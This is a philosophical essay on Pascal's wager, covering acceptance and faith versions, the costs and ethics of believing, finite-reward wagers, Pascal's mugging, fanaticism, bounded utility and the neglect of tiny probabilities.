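If nobody can believe by deciding to, "believe" may not belong in the wager's decision table as an option. Shaffer's *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* (2017) adopts the philosopher Isaac Levi's principle that an option must be something you can do if you choose to. Believing in God fails this test, so Shaffer concludes that the traditional wager is not a proper decision problem.

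Shaffer rebuilds the wager with options that people can choose. *Accepting* that God exists means committing yourself to it in practice, whether or not you believe it. The commitment has to cover every part of life and everything that follows from God's existence, because Shaffer doubts that a partial pretence would ever turn into belief. In this version, whether you believe is part of the state of the world, not one of the options. Shaffer also counts damnation as infinitely bad.

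| | God exists, you believe | God exists, you don't believe | No God, you believe | No God, you don't believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | ∞ | −∞ | Finite loss | Finite loss |
| Don't accept | ∞ | −∞ | Finite gain | Finite gain |

Shaffer says that the infinite payoffs cancel, so the choice depends on the finite ones, which are better for someone who lives as if there were no God. Pascal's conclusion would hold only if acceptance led to belief with probability 1, and it doesn't, since people can act as believers do, pretend to believe and sit through indoctrination without coming to believe.

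∞ − ∞ is undefined, so the infinite entries can't cancel and expected utility can't rank the two rows. This undermines Pascal's argument but doesn't support unbelief.

Shaffer has a fallback argument that avoids probabilities. Not accepting is at least as good as accepting in every column and better in two, so it weakly dominates. But the choice of row affects the column, because acceptance is meant to make belief more likely. Dominance is therefore as bad a guide here as it was with the coin that always lands the way you bet. Shaffer's other rule, to pick the option whose bad outcomes are least bad, also ignores this influence.

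Replacing ∞ with the surreal number ω shows how much the influence matters. Suppose her credence in God is 0.01, and she will come to believe with probability 0.4 if she accepts and 0.05 if she doesn't. Ignoring finite amounts, accepting is worth 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.6)ω = −0.002ω, and not accepting is worth 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.95)ω = −0.009ω. Both values are negative because she will probably end up an unbeliever either way, but accepting is infinitely better.

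Shaffer is right to change the label on the row of the decision table, but wrong about what follows from the change. It hardly matters if the reward is infinite, though it does if the reward is finite. Shaffer allows this in a note, where he says that with a finite reward the wager could survive without any guarantee that acceptance produces belief.

### The price of possible failure

The decision table needs an option that the wagerer can simply choose, such as "try to believe", and states that her choice doesn't affect. Whether trying *would* work is such a state, but whether she believes is not, because her choice can affect it. Let *s* be the probability that trying would work, *p* her credence that God exists and rewards belief, *G* the reward, and *c* the cost of a religious life, which we assume for now she bears whether or not the attempt succeeds.

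| | God rewards belief and trying would work (*p* × *s*) | God rewards belief and trying would fail (*p* × (1 − *s*)) | No such God (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to believe | *G* − *c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| Don't try | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward appears in only one cell, so trying has an expected utility of *s* × *p* × *G* − *c*, and it is worthwhile when

*s* × *p* × *G* > *c*

Wagering would be worth 50 if she could believe at will, using the earlier figures for delay (a credence of 0.01, a reward of 10,000 and a cost of 1 a year for fifty years). If trying works four times in ten, it is worth 40 − 50 = −10, so she should not try. With the other figures unchanged, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than even or the reward is above 12,500.

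The calculation understates Pascal's case by assuming that she keeps up a failed attempt until she dies. Suppose instead that she follows the regimen for ten years and stops if she still doesn't believe. Her expected cost is then (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 10) = 26, and trying is worth 40 − 26 = 14. Trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in six.

In another respect the estimate is too high, because people sometimes come to believe without trying. If her chance of doing so is 0.05, then trying adds only 0.35 to her chance of belief, so *s* should be about 0.35.

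The only chance that matters is *s*, her chance of coming to believe if God exists, because belief brings no reward if he does not. A God who gave faith to everyone who asked for it would make *s* close to 1. The God of the Jansenists, who gives faith only to those he has chosen, might leave *s* at zero however many masses she attended.

Things change a good deal if God rewards sincere effort, as Hájek suggested a follower of Pascal might say. If the effort earns the full reward, *s* drops out, the condition is again *p* × *G* > *c*, and trying is worth 50. If a failed but sincere attempt earns only a share *e* of the reward, trying is worth

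*p* × *G* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*) − *c*

With *s* at 0.4, a lifelong attempt is worthwhile if the share is more than one sixth. But the ten-year plan now looks weaker, because a God who rewards effort may not think much of someone who had decided in advance when to give up.

### Wagering without belief

She could also aim at acceptance instead of belief. Elizabeth Jackson's *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager* (2023) distinguishes a *doxastic wager*, in which a person believes in God or takes steps to do so, from an *acceptance wager*, in which she acts as if God exists by praying, reading scripture and joining a religious community. Jackson (2021) defines accepting a claim as treating it as true in one's practical reasoning. A lost walker may accept that a path leads to the village, and follow it, while thinking the chances are no better than even. Bennett suspects that philosophers such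 as Descartes and Newman had some mental act of this sort in mind when they described belief as voluntary.

Jackson argues that someone who wagers on God can have real faith. If you have faith that a friend's basketball team will win, you want it to win, think it has a decent chance, don't give up at the first injury, and are in some way committed to the team. Someone who has staked her life on God can meet all four conditions, and on many accounts of faith she can do so without believing. If God asks for faith and not belief, the objection that nobody can force herself to believe does not apply.

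Jackson attaches two caveats. The wagerer needs some control over the other ingredients of faith, including her desire that God exist and her resilience when evidence turns up against him. And anyone who thinks faith includes belief needs a further account of how we control what we believe. Someone who gives God's existence a probability of 0.01 can hardly have faith that he exists, though Jackson thinks faith may be compatible with lower credences than people suppose. She says a wagerer whose credence is too low for faith can still hope, which requires only that she want God to exist and not rule it out, as you can hope for a dry picnic when the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain.

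Acceptance does satisfy Levi's principle, because a person can start on it today. Whether it avoids the problem altogether depends on what God rewards, so the uncertainty is now about God's terms rather than the wagerer's mind. In Shaffer's table, a person who accepts without believing is damned as a mere simulator, while Jackson's wagerer goes to heaven if faith without belief is enough. Neither Shaffer nor Jackson can establish the point by analysing the word "faith".

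The formula for sincere effort also covers this case if *e* is the probability that God would reward a lifetime of acceptance without belief. If *e* is 0.6 and practice had no tendency to produce belief, acceptance would be worth 60 − 50 = 10. With a 0.4 chance that belief follows, it is worth 100 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) − 50 = 26. She does the same things on the first morning for either wager, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

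### Does practice change belief?

The value of *s* is a question of fact. As evidence, Pascal points to people who followed this practice and are now, as he puts it, "cured". But that group leaves out everyone who tried holy water for years and drifted away.

A lottery gives better evidence, because chance decides who takes part. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2008) compares winners and losers of Pakistan's lottery for visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. The figures here come from an article that CAIR, an American Muslim advocacy group, reposted. Nearly 140,000 people applied for 80,000 places in 2006. About six months after the pilgrims came home, a survey team traced 1,600 applicants, half of them winners. The pilgrims were 15 percent more likely to report mainstream Muslim practices such as praying five times a day, and they followed local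 Pakistani traditions less.

Clingingsmith and colleagues also report that pilgrims believed more strongly in equality and harmony among ethnic groups and Islamic sects, and were more favourable to women's education and employment. Feeling more united with other Muslims did not make them hostile to non-Muslims. The researchers think the most likely cause was contact with pilgrims from around the world, rather than any change in the pilgrims' standing at home.

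This supports part of what Pascal says. A month of shared worship changed what people thought half a year later, and the company seems to have mattered, which fits his advice to learn from believers. But everyone in the survey had applied to go to Mecca, so presumably nearly all of them believed in God before the draw. The 15 percent is a change in the reported habits of believers, so it doesn't measure *s*. Estimating *s* would require randomly assigning willing unbelievers to Pascal's regimen and counting the converts years later. A randomised study in the Philippines comes a little nearer, since it brought religious teaching to households instead of waiting for pilgrims to apply.

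Newer experiments have measured how much control people think they have over belief, rather than how much they actually have. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018), in work that Boespflug and Jackson survey, gave non-philosophers short stories about people forming beliefs and asked how far they agreed that the characters had a choice. Most agreed, and the experimenters took this as support for the view that belief is voluntary. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023) found a flaw in that inference. Their participants called a belief "chosen" even when the character had obviously acquired it by indirect means, so the answers don't show that anyone thinks people can believe just by deciding to. By that standard, Pascal's convert also chose to believe, but his opponent can accept this and still be unable to believe just by deciding to.

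Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) found that people think others have more power to change their beliefs than they themselves do, and a 2024 study by Cusimano and other colleagues found much the same. Boespflug and Jackson suggest that we know our own evidence and reasoning better than other people's, and so see more clearly what keeps our own beliefs from changing. If so, the opponent's report that he cannot believe deserves more weight than Pascal's assurance that he could.

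## What believing costs and how likely God must be to justify it

Pascal's opponent accepts that he has to bet but fears that he "may perhaps wager too much". The fear is reasonable, because any cost removes the superdominance that Pascal's first argument relies on. Suppose a religious life costs one penny more than an irreligious one. If there is no God, the wagerer ends up a penny worse off than the unbeliever, so her worst result is below his best one. Because unbelief does better in this case, wagering no longer even weakly dominates it.

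If believing has a cost, a person deciding whether to believe has to ask how likely God is and how much she stands to gain. She can skip both questions in Pascal's third argument only because the reward is infinite. Oppy adds a cost *B* to the decision table in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, and the payoff for believing if God exists becomes ∞ − *B*, which is still ∞.

### What a wagerer gives up

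Pascal admits that his reader will lose some pleasures, which he calls "poisonous", along with glory and luxury. He thinks that better pleasures will replace them, a claim that fits versions of the wager in which believing requires almost no sacrifice. A religious life also takes time and money, and some religions require far more. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, points out that the New Testament promises believers "many hardships", that saints have often lived in poverty, and that Judaism forbids idolatry even when refusing means death.

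The cost of believing also depends on what a person already believes. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, counts having to revise one's other beliefs as a cost. Many people could become theists without rethinking much else, whereas becoming a Druid would require almost anyone today to rethink nearly everything. If two religions offer about the same benefit, he says, prudence favours the one that requires less revision.

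If there is no God, the believer also spends her life with a false belief, and probably acts on it and teaches it to her children. She gives up the money and the Sundays either way, but she suffers this loss only if she is wrong. The unbeliever risks having a false belief if God exists.

Pascal himself names a further harm when he warns that his regimen will "deaden your acuteness". The French, *vous abêtira*, literally means "will make you a beast". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who does this to herself may violate a duty of the kind Kant thought we owe to ourselves. Jordan Howard Sobel weighs the damage against the possible reward, a trade the Kantian would refuse to consider. In Sobel's example, as Hájek describes it, a person thinks a one-in-three chance of eternal bliss is exactly as good as the certainty of keeping his rationality undamaged.

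Other people may also lose something when a person comes to believe. A convert may give away money her family needs, or break with friends who do not share her faith. Pascal's table omits these losses because it includes only what happens to the bettor.

### Is it wrong to wager?

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford thought that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". His essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will look after the families on board, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he got his belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford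 thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

A wagerer who follows Pascal's regimen uncomfortably resembles Clifford's shipowner, since she also sets out to quieten her doubts. But he gambled with other people's lives, whereas she mostly stakes her own. Clifford answers that no belief is a private matter. Anyone who believes for bad reasons grows credulous, and a credulous person encourages others to be careless about what they tell him. He warns that society will eventually "lose the habit of testing things" and sink back into savagery.

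Van Cleave sets out Clifford's argument as a chain of tendencies: believing on weak evidence weakens our critical powers, which makes us credulous, which leads to more deception and less trust. He objects that if each of four links holds 80% of the time, the whole chain holds only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Clifford needs only some increase in deception. A simpler objection is that one person's conversion adds almost nothing to the credulity of a whole society. If the wager is wrong because of its effect on others, the wrong is small, and an infinite or very large reward would outweigh it. Clifford can avoid this only by saying that believing without evidence is wrong whatever its effects, and his story of the shipowner doesn't show that.

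William James wrote *The Will to Believe* partly as an answer to Clifford. He pointed out that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they can conflict. A person who believes nothing makes no mistakes, but she also misses every truth. Clifford put avoiding error first, and James thought this preference came from temperament, since no evidence could establish it.

A little arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Let a true belief be worth *t* and a false one cost *e*, and let suspending judgement be worth 0. Believing something with probability *p* is then worth *pt* − (1 − *p*)*e*, which is positive when

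*p* > *e* / (*t* + *e*)

If believing a falsehood is as bad as believing a truth is good (*e* = 1), you should believe whatever is more likely than not. If it is nine times as bad (*e* = 9), you should believe a claim only when its probability is above 0.9. Clifford's demand for sufficient evidence amounts to a high value of *e*, and James denied that everyone must set it that high.

James allows people to choose what to believe only when the choice is live, forced and momentous, and the evidence cannot settle it. His argument may help someone who finds the case for God evenly balanced, but not someone who thinks the odds are a thousand to one against. Pascal's infinite reward is supposed to persuade that person too.

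Penelhum objects to God's treatment of honest unbelievers, and he thinks that anyone who adopts the belief for the sake of the reward becomes complicit in an immoral plan. If Quinn is right that God may give bliss to whom he pleases, the plan is not immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pascal never says whether the unbeliever's fate is just. Quinn's defence works if unbelievers merely miss a gift, but not if they go to hell for an honest mistake. In that case the wagerer would resemble someone who joins a tyrant's party to get the benefits. We might excuse the wagerer for only going through the motions, but Pascal wants her to come to love God.

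Voltaire complained that talk of gambling was "a bit indecent and childish" for such a serious subject, and others object that greed has no place in piety. George Schlesinger answers that the pleasure of salvation is so exalted that wanting it is a noble sort of greed. This is a fair defense of a saint who longs for God, but it is harder to defend someone who would have wagered just as readily for any other endless pleasure.

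### Can a benefit be a reason to believe?

Clifford's objection is moral, but many philosophers, known as *evidentialists*, think the wager makes a more basic mistake. They hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. If someone offers you money to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want that belief, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist to acquire it, but the money is not evidence that it is raining. *Pragmatists* reply that the benefits of a belief can be reasons for holding it. Susanna Rinard, a recent defender of this view, argues that we should judge beliefs by the same standards as actions and everything else open to rational assessment.

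The wager can survive even if the evidentialists are right. Jordan separates two questions, whether a proposition is rational to believe and whether it is rational to bring yourself to believe it. Evidentialism applies only to the first question. Going to mass is an action, and hardly anyone denies that benefits are reasons for actions. So an evidentialist can agree that it is prudent to go to mass and still say that the belief it produces will be irrational.

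Someone who cares about being rational would count that as a cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts practical rationality, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility, with theoretical rationality, which may require belief to match the evidence, and says it isn't obvious which should take priority. It cites Pascal's phrase "must renounce reason" as an admission that his advice has this cost. In the *Pensées*, though, Pascal applies the phrase to the person who refuses the bet, who would have to renounce reason to hold on to his one life when he could risk it for an infinite gain.

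Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, argues that for many people the conflict never arises. *Epistemic permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude to a claim rational. For example, a juror with inconclusive evidence might rationally either believe that Smith is guilty or suspend judgement. Jackson argues that if permissivism is true of anything, it is probably true of God's existence for most people, but does not defend permissivism in general.

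The case for this rests partly on the long history of the debate, in which every argument has met an objection that was then answered, and partly on disagreement among people who know the arguments well. Jackson cites a survey in which about 70% of professional philosophers were atheists and 15% were theists, but about 70% of philosophers of religion were theists. Jackson also asks readers whether they would be irrational to hold a different view of God on their current evidence, and expects most to say no.

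Suppose your evidence permits both theism and agnosticism, and you become a theist because of what you might gain. Jackson sees no obvious reason to call this belief irrational, since the evidence allows it. You used the possible gain only to choose between attitudes that were already rational.

Philosophers who think that evidence always supports exactly one attitude will reject the premise, and they can explain the disagreement by saying that many clever people have misjudged the evidence. Someone who accepts the premise might still object that a belief isn't rational just because the evidence permits it. If the evidence allows a juror to convict or acquit, and he convicts because he wants to get home for dinner, a rational juror could have reached the same verdict, but he didn't reach it rationally. Pragmatists would answer that a large benefit to the believer is a much better reason than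 a juror's dinner. I think the objection is strong against a belief that rests only on the reward, but weaker against a convert who weighs the evidence again and finds it good enough.

Either way, the defence applies only to people whose evidence is fairly balanced. Jackson excludes those whose evidence points strongly towards atheism, and this presumably rules out someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that God exists.

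In another of Jackson's wagers, the reward is knowledge. The argument relies on *epistemic consequentialism*, the view that a belief is rational if it leads to epistemic goods such as true beliefs. Heaven would offer endless time to question a being who knows everything, so believing in God now might lead to infinitely many true beliefs later. Belief might then be rational by the standard of truth as well as self-interest. But epistemic consequentialism would also make it rational for a chemist to believe that the moon is hollow if a rich eccentric would fund her laboratory in return. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the view.

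### The threshold

A person who has decided that wagering is permissible still needs to know whether it is worth the price. Trying to believe was worth *s* × *p* × *G* − *c*, where *s* is the chance that trying works. If she is sure to succeed, *s* is 1 and wagering is worth *pG* − *c*, so it is better than not wagering when

*p* > *c* / *G*

How likely God must be to justify belief depends only on the ratio of cost to reward. The table below gives the value of wagering, as a multiple of *c*, for three sizes of reward and three credences.

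| Reward | Threshold *c*/*G* | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cost | 1 in 10 | 4 | −0.9 | −0.999 |
| 1,000 times the cost | 1 in 1,000 | 499 | 9 | −0.9 |
| 1,000,000 times the cost | 1 in 1,000,000 | 499,999 | 9,999 | 99 |

A person with a credence of 1 in 100 should refuse the smallest reward and accept the other two. The threshold falls towards zero as the reward grows, and it is zero in the classical wager, where *G* is infinite.

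The cost of being wrong fits into the same calculation. Using *t* and *e* as before, and comparing the believer with someone who suspends judgement, wagering pays when

*p* > (*c* + *e*) / (*G* + *t* + *e*)

Suppose that a false belief is nine times as bad as the practical cost of religion, and a true one is worth as much as that cost. With a reward of 10 times the cost, the probability of God needed to justify belief rises from 1 in 10 to 10/20, or one half. With a reward of 1,000 times the cost, it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 10/1,010, or about 1 in 100. So Clifford's worry can be decisive when the reward is modest, but a very large reward outweighs it.

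The infinite reward outweighs a moral worry about wagering only if the worry has a finite size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions moral theories that assign a utility of minus infinity to any violation of a duty. If wagering violates a duty, a person who holds such a theory would have to add −∞ to the ∞ that Pascal promises. That sum is undefined, so Pascal's table can't show her that the reward outweighs the wrong.

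The formula also determines how religious she should be. An extra sacrifice is worth making if it raises her chance of the reward by more than the size of the sacrifice divided by *G*. If *G* is infinite, every sacrifice that raises the chance at all is worthwhile. Jackson considers a strict sect that bans alcohol, forbids women to wear trousers and keeps children out of state schools, and asks whether a Christian should join it just in case it is right. The reply is that such a hard life might drive her out of religion altogether, which would lower her chance of the reward. The sect's demands can therefore count against joining even when *G* is infinite. But strict observance is still the better choice for anyone who is sure she could stand it.

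Some critics think such results prove that an infinite good cannot outweigh every finite cost. Jackson discusses an offer of a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of an infinite good in return for a trillion years of torture. In Graham Oppy's example, which doesn't depend on a tiny chance, you hold 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery with an infinite prize, and you can get one more by betraying all your friends and family. If the expected value of a ticket is infinite, you should betray them.

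Jackson offers three replies. The first is to accept the results and distrust our reactions to them, since people are bad at judging large numbers. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman describes, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This difficulty with large numbers may explain why we balk at the torture, because nobody can picture an infinite good. It explains the other case less well, since we are repelled there by the betrayal, which is easy to picture. The second is to restrict the principle, so that an infinite good does not justify serious wrongdoing, or counts only when it is likely enough. The third is to give up the infinite reward.

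### Wagers with a finite reward

Bartha thinks the wager fascinates people because its infinite reward outweighs every worldly pleasure, however improbable God may be. A finite reward doesn't always outweigh them, but it fits standard decision theory, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager no longer has the same expected value as wagering outright. Jordan adds that a finite reward doesn't require heaven to last forever, so it also suits believers who think eternity is timeless. He also recommends the finite version because ordinary people could use it, and an argument meant to change people's lives should not depend on exotic numbers.

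Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober examined finite wagers in 1994 as critics. They found that a hostile god with matching rewards has to be less probable than Pascal's God, just as Apollo had to be less probable than Zeus. If *d* is the credence in the hostile god, and we put the cost back in, the condition becomes

*p* − *d* > *c* / *G*

Suppose the reward is 1,000 times the cost, so that the right-hand side is 0.001. With *p* at 0.005 and *d* at 0.003, the difference is 0.002 and wagering is worth the cost. If *d* rises to 0.0045, the difference is 0.0005 and it isn't. Mougin and Sober call a decision fragile if a slight change in a background assumption would reverse it, and they think this one is.

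Jordan answers that a finite wager is no more fragile than many sensible decisions, such as acting against global warming before the evidence was conclusive. But he assumes that the hostile theology deserves little or no weight, arguing only briefly that a god who offends our sense of fairness could not be trusted to give the promised reward. Someone who finds it unfair to reward people for betting would say the same about Pascal's God.

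Jordan also thinks a finite wager would persuade agnostics and many atheists, but not the third of atheists who consider God least likely, with credences below about 1 in 6. Hájek objects that Jordan can't know this without saying how large the reward is. The threshold formula supports his objection, because a cut-off of 1 in 6 implies a reward only six times as large as what a person gives up to live religiously, which is strangely small for heaven.

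Michael Rota's version of the wager needs a smaller reward but stronger evidence. Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, argues that anyone who can rationally give Christianity a credence of at least one half would be irrational not to commit to living a Christian life. By the formula, a credence of one half is enough whenever the reward is more than twice the cost. The commitment also doesn't require anyone to believe against the evidence. Rival gods are less of a problem too, since they and atheism together receive at most half of the credence, and a hostile god would need nearly all of that half to cancel the advantage.

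Rota gives up Pascal's claim that reason can decide nothing. He has to show that Christianity is at least as likely as not, and in *Taking Pascal's Wager* he tries to do so with a cosmological argument, the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, and the historical evidence for the resurrection. In a mostly admiring review, Jordan (2017) describes the book's wager as a tie-breaker but has doubts about the cosmological argument. Rota's principle is that anything that might not have existed has a cause. He applies it to the group of all such things and concludes that their cause must lie outside the group, and so must be a being that could not have failed to exist.

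Jordan replies that a group may not be a thing in the relevant sense. Perhaps some things of this kind had to exist, even though each of them might not have existed, just as every race must have a winner although no particular horse has to win. The cause might also be an event rather than a being, so it could lie outside the group without being God.

A reader who shares these doubts may end up with a credence of 0.2 rather than 0.5. Rota's argument then doesn't apply to her, but by the formula she should still wager if the reward is more than five times the cost. Jackson also points out that the bar could be much lower than one half if the finite reward is very large. Rota's threshold of one half is better understood as a sufficient condition that even people with a modest idea of heaven can accept.

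Hájek goes to the other extreme and makes the finite reward large enough for everybody. He considers everyone who will ever live and who gives God's existence a positive credence that is not infinitely small. Since the human race will not last for ever, there are finitely many such people, so they have a lowest credence, *p*_min. Any reward greater than *c* / *p*_min makes wagering the best bet for the most sceptical of them, and so for all the others who face the same cost. If *p*_min is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), the reward must be more than a googolplex times the cost, which is absurdly large but finite. If costs differed from person to person, the required reward would change but still be finite.

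This wager applies to everyone except strict atheists, as the original does. Like Hájek's other repairs, it gives up Pascal's idea that salvation is the best thing possible. Salvation could now be a finite life of finite happiness, and it's hard to say why God would have chosen one amount rather than a slightly larger one.

A more practical difficulty is that Hájek works out how large the reward must be from his audience's doubts, which are not evidence about heaven. An unbeliever can agree that a reward of that size would justify the wager and still ask why she should think heaven is worth so much. Pascal could answer that his religion promises infinite happiness, but no church promises a finite reward of the size Hájek needs.

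Hájek and Jackson have since suggested a way round this. People rarely have exact utilities for anything, and it would be odd to demand one for a neighbour having a can of tuna in the cupboard. So the value of salvation might be a range, from Hájek's sufficiently large number up to infinity. Every value in the range recommends wagering, so the wagerer doesn't have to say which one is right, though she still has to accept that salvation is worth at least the lowest.

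Hájek and Jackson mention Russell Hardin and James Joyce, who hold that utility, the worth of an outcome to a person, has an upper limit. If that limit is *M* and the cost of believing is *c*, the threshold credence for accepting the wager can never fall below *c* / *M*, and anyone with a lower credence should decline the wager, whatever reward God offers. Others, including Peter Fishburn, defend utilities without a limit. If they are right, a large enough finite reward brings the threshold arbitrarily close to zero.

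## When the chance of the reward is tiny, zero or undefined

Pascal thought that a vast reward makes up for a small chance of getting it, and he saw this as a strength of his argument. Many philosophers think it shows that the reasoning is flawed, since anyone could use it to take your money by promising you a large enough reward.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents this worry as a dialogue. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem its name two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with more money the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise of 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would keep a promise of 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise,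 however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion.

The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values every extra happy day the same, without limit. The mugger offers him 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for the wallet, and Pascal's credence that he will deliver is 1 in 10¹⁶. The offer is worth 10¹⁸ × 1/10¹⁶ = 100 expected days, against a cost of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Since the prize is finite, the oddities of infinity can't explain what went wrong.

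Pascal's mistake may have been to give every promise the same credence, whatever its size. If his credence in a promise of *N* happy days were instead 1 in 10*N*, a promise ten times as large would be a tenth as credible. Every promise would then have an expected value of a tenth of a happy day, too little to justify handing over his wallet. An unbeliever could treat heaven the same way, but she would need a reason for her credence to keep falling as fast as the reward grows. It is hard to see one, since a God who can give someone a century of happiness can presumably give her a million years of it.

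Hájek and Jackson mention a different reply, from Hiller and Hansen, that for every possible mugger who would reward Pascal for handing over the wallet, there is another who would reward him equally for keeping it. This is a version of the hostile god objection, and it works only if Pascal's credences in the two possibilities are almost equal. If the second credence is 2 percent lower than the first, the difference is still worth two expected days, and Pascal should still hand over the wallet. The mugger's promise to reward him for doing so is also slight evidence for the first possibility.

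### Fanaticism and the devil's deals

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the name *fanaticism* to the principle behind Pascal's decision, which is that for any sure gain, and any chance above zero, there is some finite prize so large that the chance of the prize is better than the sure gain. In his example, you can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life with it, or to research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic funds the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Since an infinite prize is better than any finite one, a fanatic must also accept Pascal's wager, whatever finite good she must give up and however small her credence in God, provided that credence is a positive real number.

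It is surprisingly hard to avoid fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous rewards. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God visits you on your deathbed and gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts your chance by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. After 693 swaps your chance is about one half. After 50,000 it is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

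Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky prospects must do one of three things. It can rank the last ticket above the first, which is fanaticism (they call it recklessness). It can reject one of the swaps, which they call timidity because it means turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can allow that the last ticket may not be better than the first, even though each ticket is better than the one before. They concentrate on the first two options.

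Fanaticism causes problems besides the lost wallet. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although Hájek and Jackson think most people would not pay more than $20 to play. By this reckoning, you should give back whatever you won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas argue that problems like this affect every fanatical theory, including those that do not use expected utility.

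Wilkinson answers the charge of absurdity by arguing that our intuitions about small chances are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust someone who treats a small chance as zero. They are weaker reasons to distrust our intuition about Bostrom's Pascal, since readers who have checked his multiplication still think he should keep his wallet.

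### Putting a limit on utility

The most natural way to reject one of the devil's swaps is to say that utility has an upper limit. Once a ticket is worth nearly the maximum, ten times as many years add almost no utility, and even a slight loss of probability outweighs that gain.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit on value makes the value of what we do depend on events that have nothing to do with us. If the value of the whole world has a maximum, and life in remote galaxies has already brought the total close to that maximum, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value.

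They also describe a raffle that gives you a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone changes the rules so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100, and 999 in the remaining case. This is clearly an improvement. Each further round of changes multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand rounds the smaller number is zero, and you have a 9.9% chance of saving a number of lives that is 1 followed by 1,003 zeros. If every step was an improvement, this is better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. In some case of this kind, a timid theory has to deny that the final raffle is better than the original.

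In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) adds an objection to putting a limit on utility. If someone who does this also thinks that the value of a population is the sum of the value of its lives, their theory will sometimes recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

Wilkinson thinks that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply every prize in both by the same number. This fails if, for example, *x* happy days have a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which can never reach 1. A 1 in 10 chance of 20 days is then better than one sure day (an expected utility of 0.0020 against 0.0010). But when we multiply the prizes by 1,000, the order reverses, and 1,000 sure days are better than a 1 in 10 chance of 20,000 (0.5 against 0.095).

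That last preference does not look irrational in someone thinking about her own life, and the wager is about the bettor's own good. The raffle and the distant galaxies are about the good of many people, where it is much harder to believe that the ten-thousandth life matters less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra happy years has a limit even for one person, but they accept that such a limit is more plausible than a limit on the value of other goods. Someone who believes in this limit can refuse the mugger, but she can't dismiss Pascal so easily, because her credence in God may be above the threshold that the limit sets.

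### Ignoring very small chances

Another way to justify keeping the wallet is to treat a sufficiently small chance as zero. Beckstead and Thomas quote a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to 0. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome whose probability is exactly 0, but nobody has the time or ability to work out probabilities with perfect precision. A reasonable rule must therefore allow a margin of error around 0, and we may ignore any outcome whose probability falls within it.

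Wilkinson answers that if rules must tolerate small errors, the rule about the margin must too. If we may ignore chances below *ε*, we may also ignore chances below 2*ε*, then 3*ε*, and eventually all chances. He adds that Smith prefers a version in which the margin varies from one decision to the next, and can be smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the list of outcomes is finite. That version doesn't release anyone from the wager, because Pascal's table has only four outcomes. An unbeliever needs a fixed margin to escape the wager, such as the one the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed.

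Bradley Monton has a different argument for ignoring small chances. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, but we each live only once. Even if the mugger came back with the same offer every day for eighty years, and Pascal always paid, his 29,200 payments would give him only about 1 chance in 340 billion of ever receiving anything.
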